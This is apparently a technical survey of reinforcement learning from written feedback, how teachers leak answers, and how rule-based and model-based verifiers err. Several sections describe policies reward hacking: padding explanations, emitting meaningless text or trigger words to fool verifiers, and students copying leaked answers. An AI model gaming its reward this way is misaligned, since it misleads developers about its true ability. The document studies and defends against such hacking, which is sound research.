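In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student and the much larger Qwen3-235B as the teacher. One of their problems is to find the largest possible sum of the cubes of 1,970 positive integers that add up to 2,007.

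In its first attempt, the student correctly works out that one number should be 38 and the other 1,969 numbers should each be 1, but it makes an addition error and answers 59,110. The teacher receives the problem and the attempt, and writes that the approach is right but that 54,872 + 1,969 is 56,841. The student then receives the problem, its attempt and the critique, and writes a new solution that ends in 56,841. Each correct attempt earns its own reward. In longer versions, the exchange continues until the student answers correctly or runs out of turns.

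A tester can measure *first-attempt success*, the share of problems solved before any feedback, and *success after feedback*, the share solved by the end of the conversation. The difference gives a third quantity:

gain per round = (success after feedback − first-attempt success) ÷ rounds of feedback

A student that solves 40 of 100 problems at first and 64 after two rounds gains 12 points per round. This figure tends to fall as a student improves, because fewer failures remain to be fixed, so it helps to also report the share of initial failures fixed, which here is 24 of 60, or 40 per cent.

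MINT, a 2023 benchmark, measured success after feedback from a teacher that based its guidance on the correct solution. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) kept this design in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* but switched to olympiad problems, because models already solved too many of MINT's maths problems in one attempt.

### When the teacher gives the answer away

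The critique in the cubes example contains the answer. A student could copy it without understanding the problem, and the problem would still count as solved after feedback. Qwen3-235B's prompt contained only the problem and the student's attempt, so it must have worked out the sum itself. In another of Song and colleagues' examples, a route-finding puzzle, its critique listed every cell on a correct path. Hiding the answer from the teacher therefore doesn't prevent leaks if the teacher can solve the problem. A teacher that is given the answer, as in MINT, can also leak it on problems it couldn't solve itself.

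Suppose a student solves 40 of 100 problems before feedback, 12 more after hints, and another 20 by copying answers the teacher states. Success after feedback is 72 per cent, but it would have been 52 per cent without the leaked answers. If this happens in training, the reward also teaches the student to copy answers or ask for them. The student would then score much lower with a stricter teacher at test time.

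In *MulFeRL*, a method for training on written feedback, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instruct the teacher not to reveal the final answer or a full solution. A tester should still search the feedback for the answer. The tester can also change the numbers in the problem after the correction, because a student that only copied the answer will probably fail the new version.

Part of the gain may also come from having another try. One of Song and colleagues' students took 14 steps over a logic puzzle without deducing anything, then correctly named which of five characters were liars. A tester can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the extra attempt by replacing the critique with a bare verdict of right or wrong. Li and colleagues did this with a trained Qwen3-4B student, whose average scores on eight maths, science and general reasoning benchmarks are shown below.

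| Feedback from GPT-4o before the final attempt | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.8 |
| Verdict only | 67.2 |
| Full written feedback | 70.2 |
| Written feedback based on the opposite verdict | 63.9 |
| Written feedback with a corrupted diagnosis | 64.7 |

The verdict alone added 0.4 points, which is within the variation between runs. The explanation added about 3 more, although some of that could still come from leaked answers. The student also followed bad feedback, and did worse than it would have with none.

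### Better in conversation but no better alone

Users often want a good answer on the first try, so Song and colleagues tested whether training with critiques also improves first attempts. They compared ordinary GRPO on single attempts with GRPO on conversations made up of an attempt, a critique and a second attempt, and then tried two changes to the training objective. The table shows the results for the route-finding puzzle Shortest Path and for MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

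| Training | Shortest Path, first attempt (%) | Shortest Path, after feedback (%) | MATH-500, first attempt (%) | MATH-500, after feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 3.4 | 37.6 | 58.3 |
| GRPO, one attempt | 38.5 | – | 52.6 | – |
| GRPO, two attempts | 38.4 | 83.6 | 52.3 | 69.2 |
| Self-distillation | 83.0 | 89.2 | 54.8 | 72.5 |
| Feedback modelling | 90.5 | 97.6 | 56.7 | 77.1 |

Song and colleagues say that two-attempt training yields little gain on first attempts. More precisely, it improved first attempts as much as ordinary training did, so the critiques added nothing. The one clear exception was Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid, where first-attempt success was 95.0 per cent after two-attempt training and 12.5 per cent after ordinary training. It isn't clear why.

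Training on two attempts hardly changed how often the student repaired its failures after a critique on MATH-500. The untrained student repaired 33 per cent and the trained student 35 per cent, so nearly all of the trained student's higher score after feedback came from better first attempts. On Shortest Path, the share repaired rose from zero to 73 per cent, but a critique there may give the route, so the student may partly have learned to copy it.

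*Self-distillation* trains the student to produce its revised answer when it sees only the original problem. It also changes the baseline for the reward. Suppose two of eight first attempts succeed, and all eight succeed after a critique. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from the revised answers, since they all earn the same reward. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the first attempts instead:

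advantage of a revised answer = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75

*Feedback modelling* keeps the two-attempt training and also teaches the student to predict the words of the critique from the problem and its own attempt. This gives the student practice at recognising its mistakes.

Both methods more than doubled first-attempt success on Shortest Path, where the same program generated the training and test puzzles. On MATH-500, they beat two-attempt GRPO by only 2.5 and 4.4 points. Li and colleagues re-ran feedback modelling with GPT-4o as the teacher. It averaged 62.8 per cent with a Qwen3-4B student, against 61.2 for GRPO, and 39.1 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 39.6. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully, but their results suggest the gains on puzzles are unusually large.

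### The training teacher and the test teacher

Cook and colleagues named their method after *social meta-learning*, the process by which children learn how to learn from other people. They trained Gemma-3-12B on 2,000 olympiad problems in conversations of up to four turns with a teacher that had the correct answer. They tested it on 500 new problems, allowing up to ten turns.

Cook and colleagues found that stronger teachers helped an untrained student more than weaker ones did. When students had trained with different teachers but were all tested with Gemma-3-12B as the teacher, the choice of training teacher mattered much less. They conclude that training doesn't require a stronger teacher.

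This comparison may slightly favour the weaker teacher, Gemma-3-12B, because the student that trained with it was also tested with it. A student trained on more detailed corrections might have shown an advantage with a stronger test teacher. Stronger teachers also helped the untrained student more, possibly because they explained better or because they revealed more of the answer.

Another of their tests avoids the problem of leaked answers. A model playing a lazy user gives the student a problem in pieces, one per turn, and doesn't correct anything. The pieces are parts of the question, so the student can't score higher by copying an answer. On maths problems, the untrained student solved 62.7 per cent, a student trained on single attempts solved 63.7, and one trained in conversation solved 69.9. When they saw the whole problem at once, the two trained students scored 94.4 and 94.1 per cent.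 As in most of Song and colleagues' results, conversational training gave no extra benefit on first attempts.

*MulFeRL* seems to contradict both findings, since its training feedback improved first attempts and the choice of teacher made a clear difference. The student attempts each problem eight times. If all eight fail, GRPO has nothing to learn from, so the teacher summarises the mistakes and suggests fixes, and the student makes eight more attempts. This can happen up to twice. If some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO compares them as usual. If all of them succeed, a separate objective favours them over the earlier failures.

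Li and colleagues trained students on 4,000 maths problems with feedback from different models. They then tested the students on the same eight benchmarks, with one attempt and no feedback.

| Source of training feedback | Qwen3-4B student (%) | Qwen2.5-7B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 61.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 61.3 | 43.4 |
| Untrained copy of the student | 65.6 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.8 | 45.1 |
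| GPT-4o | 68.4 | 46.3 |

The Qwen3-4B student scored 7.1 points higher when trained with GPT-4o's feedback than with GRPO. With its own feedback it scored 4.4 points higher than with GRPO, so a developer could get about 60 per cent of the benefit without a stronger model. Feedback from the small Qwen3-1.7B did not help this student, but it added 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B, which had started from a much lower score.

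These results are compatible with Cook and colleagues' because Cook and colleagues tested how well students used a teacher's help, while Li and colleagues tested what students could do alone. A student might learn to act on corrections from almost any competent teacher, but learn more maths from a teacher that finds the student's mistakes more reliably.

The teachers also had different information. Cook and colleagues' teacher had the correct answer, so even a weak model could identify when the student was wrong. Li and colleagues' teacher was told that the attempts had failed but had to find the mistake itself, so its ability at maths mattered more.

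The contrast with Song and colleagues' two-attempt GRPO probably comes from the training method. *MulFeRL* calls the teacher only when every attempt has failed, and places the feedback at the start of the student's own reasoning. In the test, when no teacher is present, the student can fill that space with its own plan and list of likely pitfalls, which may help it use what it learned from feedback. The format alone doesn't explain the improvement, because GRPO's average fell from 61.2 to 58.5 when Li and colleagues imposed the same format on it.

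Li and colleagues also tested students after one round of GPT-4o feedback. The GRPO student, which had never trained with feedback, rose from 61.2 to 64.8 per cent, and the *MulFeRL* student rose from 68.4 to 72.1. The gains were almost equal, so nearly all of *MulFeRL*'s advantage was already there on the first attempt. Someone who saw only the scores after feedback could easily have concluded that *MulFeRL* had made the student better at using feedback.

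None of these three studies trained students with several teachers and then tested each student with all of them. Suh and colleagues ran a similar cross-evaluation with simulated users. Running one with as few as two teachers would show whether students adapt to their own teacher's way of giving feedback.

### When one model is both teacher and examiner

Such adaptation is harder to detect when the model that gives the feedback also judges the test. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate people, using written feedback from GPT-5-nano. On Sotopia, a test of social skills, the model scored 0.470, compared with 0.423 after ordinary GRPO. But GPT-5-nano also judged that test, so the model may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-5-nano scores highly.

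Their multiple-choice tests are more informative because they have fixed answers. On TwinVoice, where the model picks the reply a particular person would write, accuracy rose from 47 to 61 per cent. With 100 questions, that difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Feedback from people

Song, Cook, Li and their colleagues used language models to write the feedback in both training and testing, so their results don't show that a student model trained this way would make good use of corrections from people. Cook and colleagues cite earlier work that trained models on human-written critiques, but that work aimed to improve single answers rather than the use of feedback in conversation.

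People may give shorter and vaguer corrections than GPT-4o, and their corrections are sometimes wrong. In Li and colleagues' experiment, reversing the verdicts lowered the student's score on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions, from 54.1 to 46.2 per cent, which suggests how much mistaken corrections could matter. A test with people should therefore include some mistaken corrections and record how often the student changes a right answer in response.

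## Choosing between a rule and a model as the source of reward

Written feedback can explain a mistake, but reinforcement learning also needs a numerical reward for every attempt. When a task has a right answer, a verifier supplies that reward, and the developer must choose a program or a language model as the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Most of the training studies used mathematics problems, and none examined verifier errors while training an agent on long tasks with tools, so the results apply to a booking agent only by analogy.

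### How each kind checks an answer

A rule-based verifier for mathematics first extracts the final answer from the response, usually from a box that the prompt requires. It then normalises the answer, such as by removing spaces, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. Simple verifiers compare the text, while better ones also accept 0.5 for 1/2. For code, the verifier runs unit tests, which call a function with chosen inputs and check what it returns. For τ-bench, it compares the final database with a stored correct version.

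*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a right answer that a rule rejects. A problem asks for an acute angle, the reference answer is π/4, and the model answers 45°. These are the same angle, but the program cannot determine from the two expressions that one is in radians and the other in degrees. A small language model, given only the two answers, converted one into the other and accepted 45° as correct. A rule could also wrongly reject a message from an agent that has to tell a customer that 10 shirts are in stock, because a search for "10" would miss "ten".

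A model-based verifier reads the reference answer and the agent's answer, sometimes along with the question, and writes a verdict. It can handle unexpected wording, but it may accept an answer that no rule would pass. One verifier that Huang and colleagues trained accepted responses containing only a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text.

### What the errors do to a measured gain

Suppose a share *p* of an agent's answers is right, and the verifier wrongly rejects a share *n* of those. The other 1 − *p* are wrong, and the verifier wrongly accepts a share *f* of them. The share it accepts overall is then:

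measured accuracy = (1 − *n*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (1 − *f* − *n*)*p*

With *f* = 0.02 and *n* = 0.10, an agent whose true success rate rises from 0.50 to 0.60 has a measured rate that rises from 0.460 to 0.548. The verifier measures 8.8 points of the 10-point gain, which is a tolerable error.

More seriously, training can change the error rates. If the agent learns to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts, *f* might rise to 0.15 while *p* stays at 0.50. The score would then be 0.525, a gain of 6.5 points with no improvement in accuracy. A drop in false negatives can also raise the score. If the agent only learns to write its answers in the format the rule accepts, so that *n* falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the score rises from 0.460 to 0.500.

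Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for many verifiers. The last two columns of this table apply the formula to three of them.

| Verifier | False positive rate (%) | False negative rate (%) | Score of an agent that is right half the time | What a 10-point gain looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.0 | 10.4 | 44.8 | 9.0 |
| Language-model verifier | 33.6 | 16.2 | 58.7 | 5.0 |
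| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0 | 39.2 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

The same agent could score from 31 to 59, depending on the verifier. The first two verifiers were tested on MATH-500. The reward model's measured false positive rate may be too low, because the wrong answers in its test were artificial corruptions rather than a policy's own mistakes.

The table also shows that models sometimes err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Rules that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, while unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong solutions, because they cover only some inputs. But when language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9 per cent of the new tests were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

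### Rules miss more right answers from stronger models

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets used for reinforcement learning and gathered 8,000 answers from models of different strengths. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference. People also checked 1,000 answers, including some from general science, and their judgments agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's.

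The next table gives *recall*, the share of right answers that a verifier accepts (1 − *n*), for answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of those models. The last column gives recall on a separate set of questions from fields such as physics and finance.

| Rule-based verifier | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
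| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

When the three rule-based verifiers accepted an answer, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time. Verl, which mainly compares text, rejects 14 per cent of right answers on average, and Huang and colleagues emphasise this figure as the rate for rules in general. The other two reject 7 or 8 per cent of right answers in mathematics, so a developer who uses Verl could remove almost half of these errors by switching to one of them. Outside mathematics, even the best of the three rejects about four in ten right answers.

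The Hugging Face verifier also had lower recall for stronger models, averaging 92 per cent for the two that reason at length before answering. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers are more difficult for a rule to match. If recall also fell as a model improved during training, the rule would understate the model's progress. Suppose *f* is zero and *n* rises from 0.05 to 0.12 while true accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.60. The score would rise from 0.475 to 0.528, about half the real gain.

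However, this trend comes from comparing different models, not from following one policy through training. A policy trained on a rule's reward also learns which formats the rule accepts, and that would reduce *n*. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how varied the answers are.

### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues used a *hybrid verifier* to recover the right answers that rules miss. The Hugging Face rule checks every answer first, and a language model then checks only those the rule rejects. The team fine-tuned the language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on about 20,000 verification examples. On the answers that the rule had rejected, fine-tuning raised recall from 49 to 62 per cent and *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, from 68 to 73 per cent.

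They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using different verifiers. The maths columns give average scores on six benchmarks, and the last column gives scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Verifier in training | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
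| Rule, then the original 1.5B model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rule, then the team's fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The team's fine-tuned model classified fixed answers better than the original but trained a worse policy, and the training curves show why. GPT-4o provided a reference score at each checkpoint by judging the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. With the fine-tuned model on DeepscaleR, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the reference score later fell steeply. The two scores diverged after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. With the rule alone or the original model, the training reward on DeepscaleR stayed close to the reference score. The table reports the best checkpoint from each run, so the 55.6 doesn't reflect that policy's later decline.

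These results don't prove that fine-tuning makes a verifier easier to exploit. General-verifier, which other researchers had fine-tuned for the same job, produced good policies on all three collections. The team's fine-tuned model saw the original question, while the one without fine-tuning saw only the two answers, so the prompt may have contributed to the difference. The hybrid's 3.6-point advantage over the rule on GPQA-Diamond could easily be chance, because that benchmark has only 198 questions.

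Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers with wrong answers designed to deceive them. The fine-tuned model accepted between 11 and 35 per cent of these, depending on the type, and the original accepted between 5 and 26 per cent. But the fine-tuned model accepted meaningless text less often than the original did (10.6 per cent compared with 20.8), even though the policy exploited it partly by writing meaningless text. Such a test can reveal a weakness without showing whether a policy will exploit it. The team suspects that its policy was too weak to exploit the original model, so a stronger policy might succeed.

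The most robust model, xVerify-3B, gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning first. It accepted at most 1.1 per cent of any type shown in the main results. When the team used it in a hybrid verifier, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference score throughout. This result comes from one training run, but it supports the team's advice to prefer such *discriminative* verifiers over ones that write out their reasoning.

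Accuracy on fixed answers can still help rule out very poor verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it.

### Which errors a policy can exploit

Some verifier errors are random, in the sense that they depend only on whether the answer is right. The policy can't learn to cause them. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *n* and a wrong one earns *f*, and GRPO learns from the difference between them:

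*J* = (1 − *n*) − *f* = 1 − *f* − *n*

This is the same factor that shrinks a measured gain. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that random errors mainly slow learning if *J* is above zero. At zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. The same boundary appeared in the paper's programming experiments with artificial errors.

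In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the rewards for a whole group of attempts. Reversing 20 per cent of groups lowered the final score by less than a point, although the confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. Reversing the rewards of individual attempts did more damage, and a rate of 10 per cent lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a few wrong rewards in many groups can distort more comparisons than reversing all the rewards in a few groups.

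Errors that depend on what the policy writes can be far worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added artificial faults to an exact verifier for arithmetic problems. One fault made it accept any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another any answer containing "python". According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a policy trained without faults solved 85.6 per cent of problems, one trained with the "Certainly" fault solved 64.3 per cent, and one trained with the "python" fault solved 0.6 per cent.

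The policy trained with "Certainly" added the word and mostly kept doing the arithmetic correctly. It stopped improving because the verifier soon accepted every attempt, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. The policy trained with "python" began to write code and make up the code's output, so the reward favoured a habit that made its answers wrong.

The error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. In another test, Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. When they accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, there were fewer errors at the start but the resulting policies were worse than when they accepted both. A verifier that rejected every answer in English started with a false negative rate of nearly 100 per cent but only delayed learning. The Qwen policy switched to Chinese and then improved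 at arithmetic.

Errors in real verifiers are sometimes harmless too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained policies with incomplete unit tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the missing tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow during training, so the policies apparently hadn't learned to seek out the gaps. Still, close to half of the excess reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that could be identified in advance. A developer should therefore check each task for weak tests, even if the average error rate seems acceptable.

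### An exact score for every attempt

Researchers usually have to judge reward hacking with another imperfect scorer, such as GPT-4o. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues avoided this by using a task whose true score a program can calculate exactly. Access rules determine whether an AI agent may carry out an action, based on ten features such as the tool, the target and the user's role. The policy model must explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can check them all and find the smallest sets of features that determine each decision.

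The true score rewards an explanation for including the features that matter and leaving out the rest. Arunkumar and colleagues built seven types of faulty verifier. Before training, they measured each one's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each verifier and recorded the true score of every attempt. The policy scored 0.731 before this training.

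| Verifier in training | Selection error | True score afterwards (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses outdated access rules | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Checks only that no necessary feature is missing | 0.132 | 0.692 |
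| Misreads 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The sufficiency check shows how a policy can exploit a reward that looks reasonable. In one explanation from late in training, the policy named eight features, though only three determined the decision. The eight included those three, so the explanation passed the check. If no other features mattered, its true score would be only about 0.55, because the other five were irrelevant. In one run, the score from this check reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667.

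The verifier that checked only the decision failed in a different way, by giving no signal in 137 of the 150 training steps. It judged every decision correctly, but nearly every attempt got the decision right. That might be acceptable to a developer who only wants correct decisions, but getting sound explanations as well requires rewarding them.

The language-model judge did no measurable harm. It gave somewhat inaccurate scores but mostly ranked the explanations correctly, and GRPO depends on the ranking. This was a single run with a judge that had an easier task than most, since it only had to identify which features an explanation named.

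After adjusting for training steps that gave no signal, Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too highly on average, do more damage for a given selection error than pessimistic ones. Without the adjustment, misreading 15 per cent of features did about as much harm as the sufficiency check. The sufficiency check caused a loss of 0.218 in the original experiment but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repetitions with different software, and the team couldn't explain the difference. Because every repetition showed some loss but the size varied, selection error seems useful for spotting a risky verifier but not for predicting how much harm it will do.

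### Fuzzing a verifier before training

Most developers can't calculate a true score, but they can test a verifier with answers they know to be wrong. Software engineers call this *fuzzing* when a program generates many altered inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied it to verifiers for mathematics, code and tool calls, giving the same wrong answers to verifiers with deliberate bugs and to stricter ones. The buggy verifiers accepted 83 per cent of the wrong maths answers, 87 per cent of the wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of the wrong programs, while the stricter ones accepted none.

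The strict verifiers' perfect result isn't surprising, since Ray knew which bugs to guard against. The improvement from each additional check is more useful to know. These are the figures for tool calls, such as scheduling an event or sending an email.

| Checks in place | Wrong tool calls accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87.4 |
| + Correct tool name | 74.8 |
| + Correct values | 37.4 |
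| + No extra fields | 24.8 |
| + No duplicate fields | 12.4 |
| + Nothing except the tool call | 0.0 |

Checking the values brought the largest improvement. A verifier that checks only whether a booking request has a date and a passenger name would reward an agent even if both were wrong.

Ray also tested existing open-source verifiers. Math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong. All 10 gave the right number without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on what the task requires. A stricter verifier accepted none of the 60 and all 40 right answers, so these examples don't show the trade-off between strictness and flexibility that Ray describes. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. A fuzzing report should therefore include how many answers the verifier could parse and how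 many right answers it accepted.

Ray didn't train a language model with these verifiers, so his results show which errors exist but not which ones a policy would exploit. Still, the test needs no GPUs and takes little effort, so it is a sensible step before any expensive training run.

### Training with one kind and testing with the other

An agent trained with a model-based verifier may lose part of its apparent gain when a program checks its work. To test this, Plesner and colleagues had a language model predict whether code would pass its unit tests and used those predictions as the reward. They then ran the real tests on new problems.

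| Source of reward | Best score on real tests | Final score on real tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

The policy trained with the larger judge peaked at 93 per cent of the improvement that real tests produced. The one trained with the smaller judge peaked at 53 per cent, then got worse even as the judge gave it higher scores. Both judges accepted over 90 per cent of right answers, so the smaller judge's weakness was more likely that it accepted too many wrong ones. Plesner and colleagues trained one policy with each judge, and the judges may differ in more than their error rates, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

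Training with a rule and testing with a model is usually safer, because rules for final answers rarely reward wrong ones. The measured gain can still shrink in testing if the agent mainly learned the rule's preferred format. Suppose an agent's true accuracy rises from 50 to 55 per cent, while the share of its right answers that the rule rejects falls from 20 to 5 per cent. If the rule never accepts a wrong answer, the agent's score under the rule rises from 40.0 to 52.3. More than half of that 12.3-point gain comes from formatting. If a model ignores formatting, rejects 2 per cent of right answers and accepts 2 per cent of wrong ones, the score under the model rises from 50.0 to 54.8, a gain of 4.8 points, which is close to the true gain of 5.

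In either direction, the tester should also score the untrained agent with both verifiers, and people should read a sample of the answers on which the verifiers disagree. τ-bench's database check and its participants disagreed, which shows that a program isn't automatically the better reference.

### When to combine them

A hybrid verifier helps if it rescues more right answers than it lets through wrong ones. Suppose the rule accepts almost no wrong answers and rejects a share *n* of right ones. The model then accepts a share *r* of the right answers that the rule rejected, and a share *g* of the wrong ones. The change in *J* is:

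change in *J* = *n* × *r* − *g*

If the rule rejects 7 per cent of right answers and the model accepts half of those, the hybrid improves the signal only if the model accepts fewer than 3.5 per cent of wrong answers. If the rule rejects 53 per cent of right answers, as the Hugging Face verifier did on WebInstruct-Verified, the limit rises to 26.5 per cent. A hybrid is therefore most useful where right answers take many forms, and adds risk for little benefit where a rule already accepts nearly all of them.

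The formula assumes that *g* stays constant, which it won't if the policy learns to exploit the model. Applying the rule first doesn't protect against this, because every wrong answer that the rule rejects still goes to the model. The verifier that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiments was part of such a hybrid.

Hybrids have brought modest improvements so far. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points on DeepscaleR with 25.7 per cent more training time. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, another hybrid, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6 per cent more time per step.

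Unit tests, by contrast, tend to accept incorrect programs, so the second check should examine the programs that pass. Rechecking rejected programs would only add false positives. The second check could be a set of hidden tests or a model that looks for bugs, though a model would also reject some correct programs.

Whether the reward comes from a rule or a model, developers should also score a sample of the policy's answers with a more trustworthy verifier throughout training. A growing gap between the two verifiers' scores is the clearest warning of reward hacking. Egashira and colleagues also used an exact verifier for some training steps. Using it every tenth step was mostly enough to rescue policies that would otherwise have stopped improving, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

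## Training on one judge's scores and testing with another's

For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a short story, a judge's score has to serve as the reward. Developers usually validate the judge first by comparing its scores with scores from people or a stronger model on a sample of responses. But high agreement on that sample doesn't mean the judge will still be accurate at the end of training, because by then the policy will be writing different responses.

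Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 92 per cent of ordinary responses but always approves one kind of bad response, which makes up 0.1 per cent of what the starting policy writes. A validation sample of 1,000 responses would contain about one of these, and the measured agreement would be 91.9 per cent. Reinforcement learning then makes that kind of response more common, because it always earns full marks. Once it makes up 40 per cent of the policy's output, the judge is right only 55 per cent of the time, although the judge hasn't changed. Testing with a second judge can expose the problem only if that judge doesn't make the same mistake.

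### How far a policy can move before it gets worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a design that later studies copied. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses instead. The team trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a policy against one of them and tracked the large model's score as the reference.

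They optimised using reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy generates *n* responses and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy.

To measure how far the result had moved from the starting policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response that the new policy writes, this takes the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy was to write it than the old one, and then averages over responses. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and the starting policy's score set to 0, these curves fitted the reference score:

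best-of-n: reference score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: reference score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Both α and β are fitted to the data. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. The slope is α − 2β*d*, so the score peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β, where it equals α² ÷ 4β.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the score peaks at 1.25, where *d* = 2.5 and the KL divergence is 6.25. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*, so the peak corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses.

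| Responses to choose from | KL divergence | *d* | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In the experiments, the small reward model's own score kept rising, roughly in proportion to *d*. A developer who saw only that score would choose from 60,000 responses and get a slightly worse result than by choosing from 100. In reinforcement learning, the testing judge's score peaks where log *d* = α ÷ β − 1.

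Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to 1,000 responses, and the curve then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before its reference score fell. More training data helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their reference scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had the same effect as stopping training early, because the reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved.

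Gao and colleagues distinguish two causes of the lost improvement. The first is that the highest-scoring response usually got part of its score from a lucky error, so its true quality is lower than the score suggests. With ordinary random errors, this effect shrinks the gain but never reverses it. The second, to which they mainly attribute the reversal, is that the policy leaves the range of responses on which the reward model was accurate. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

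The same kind of curve appears in methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the reference score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the policy may use:

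achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log *M* and *K*)

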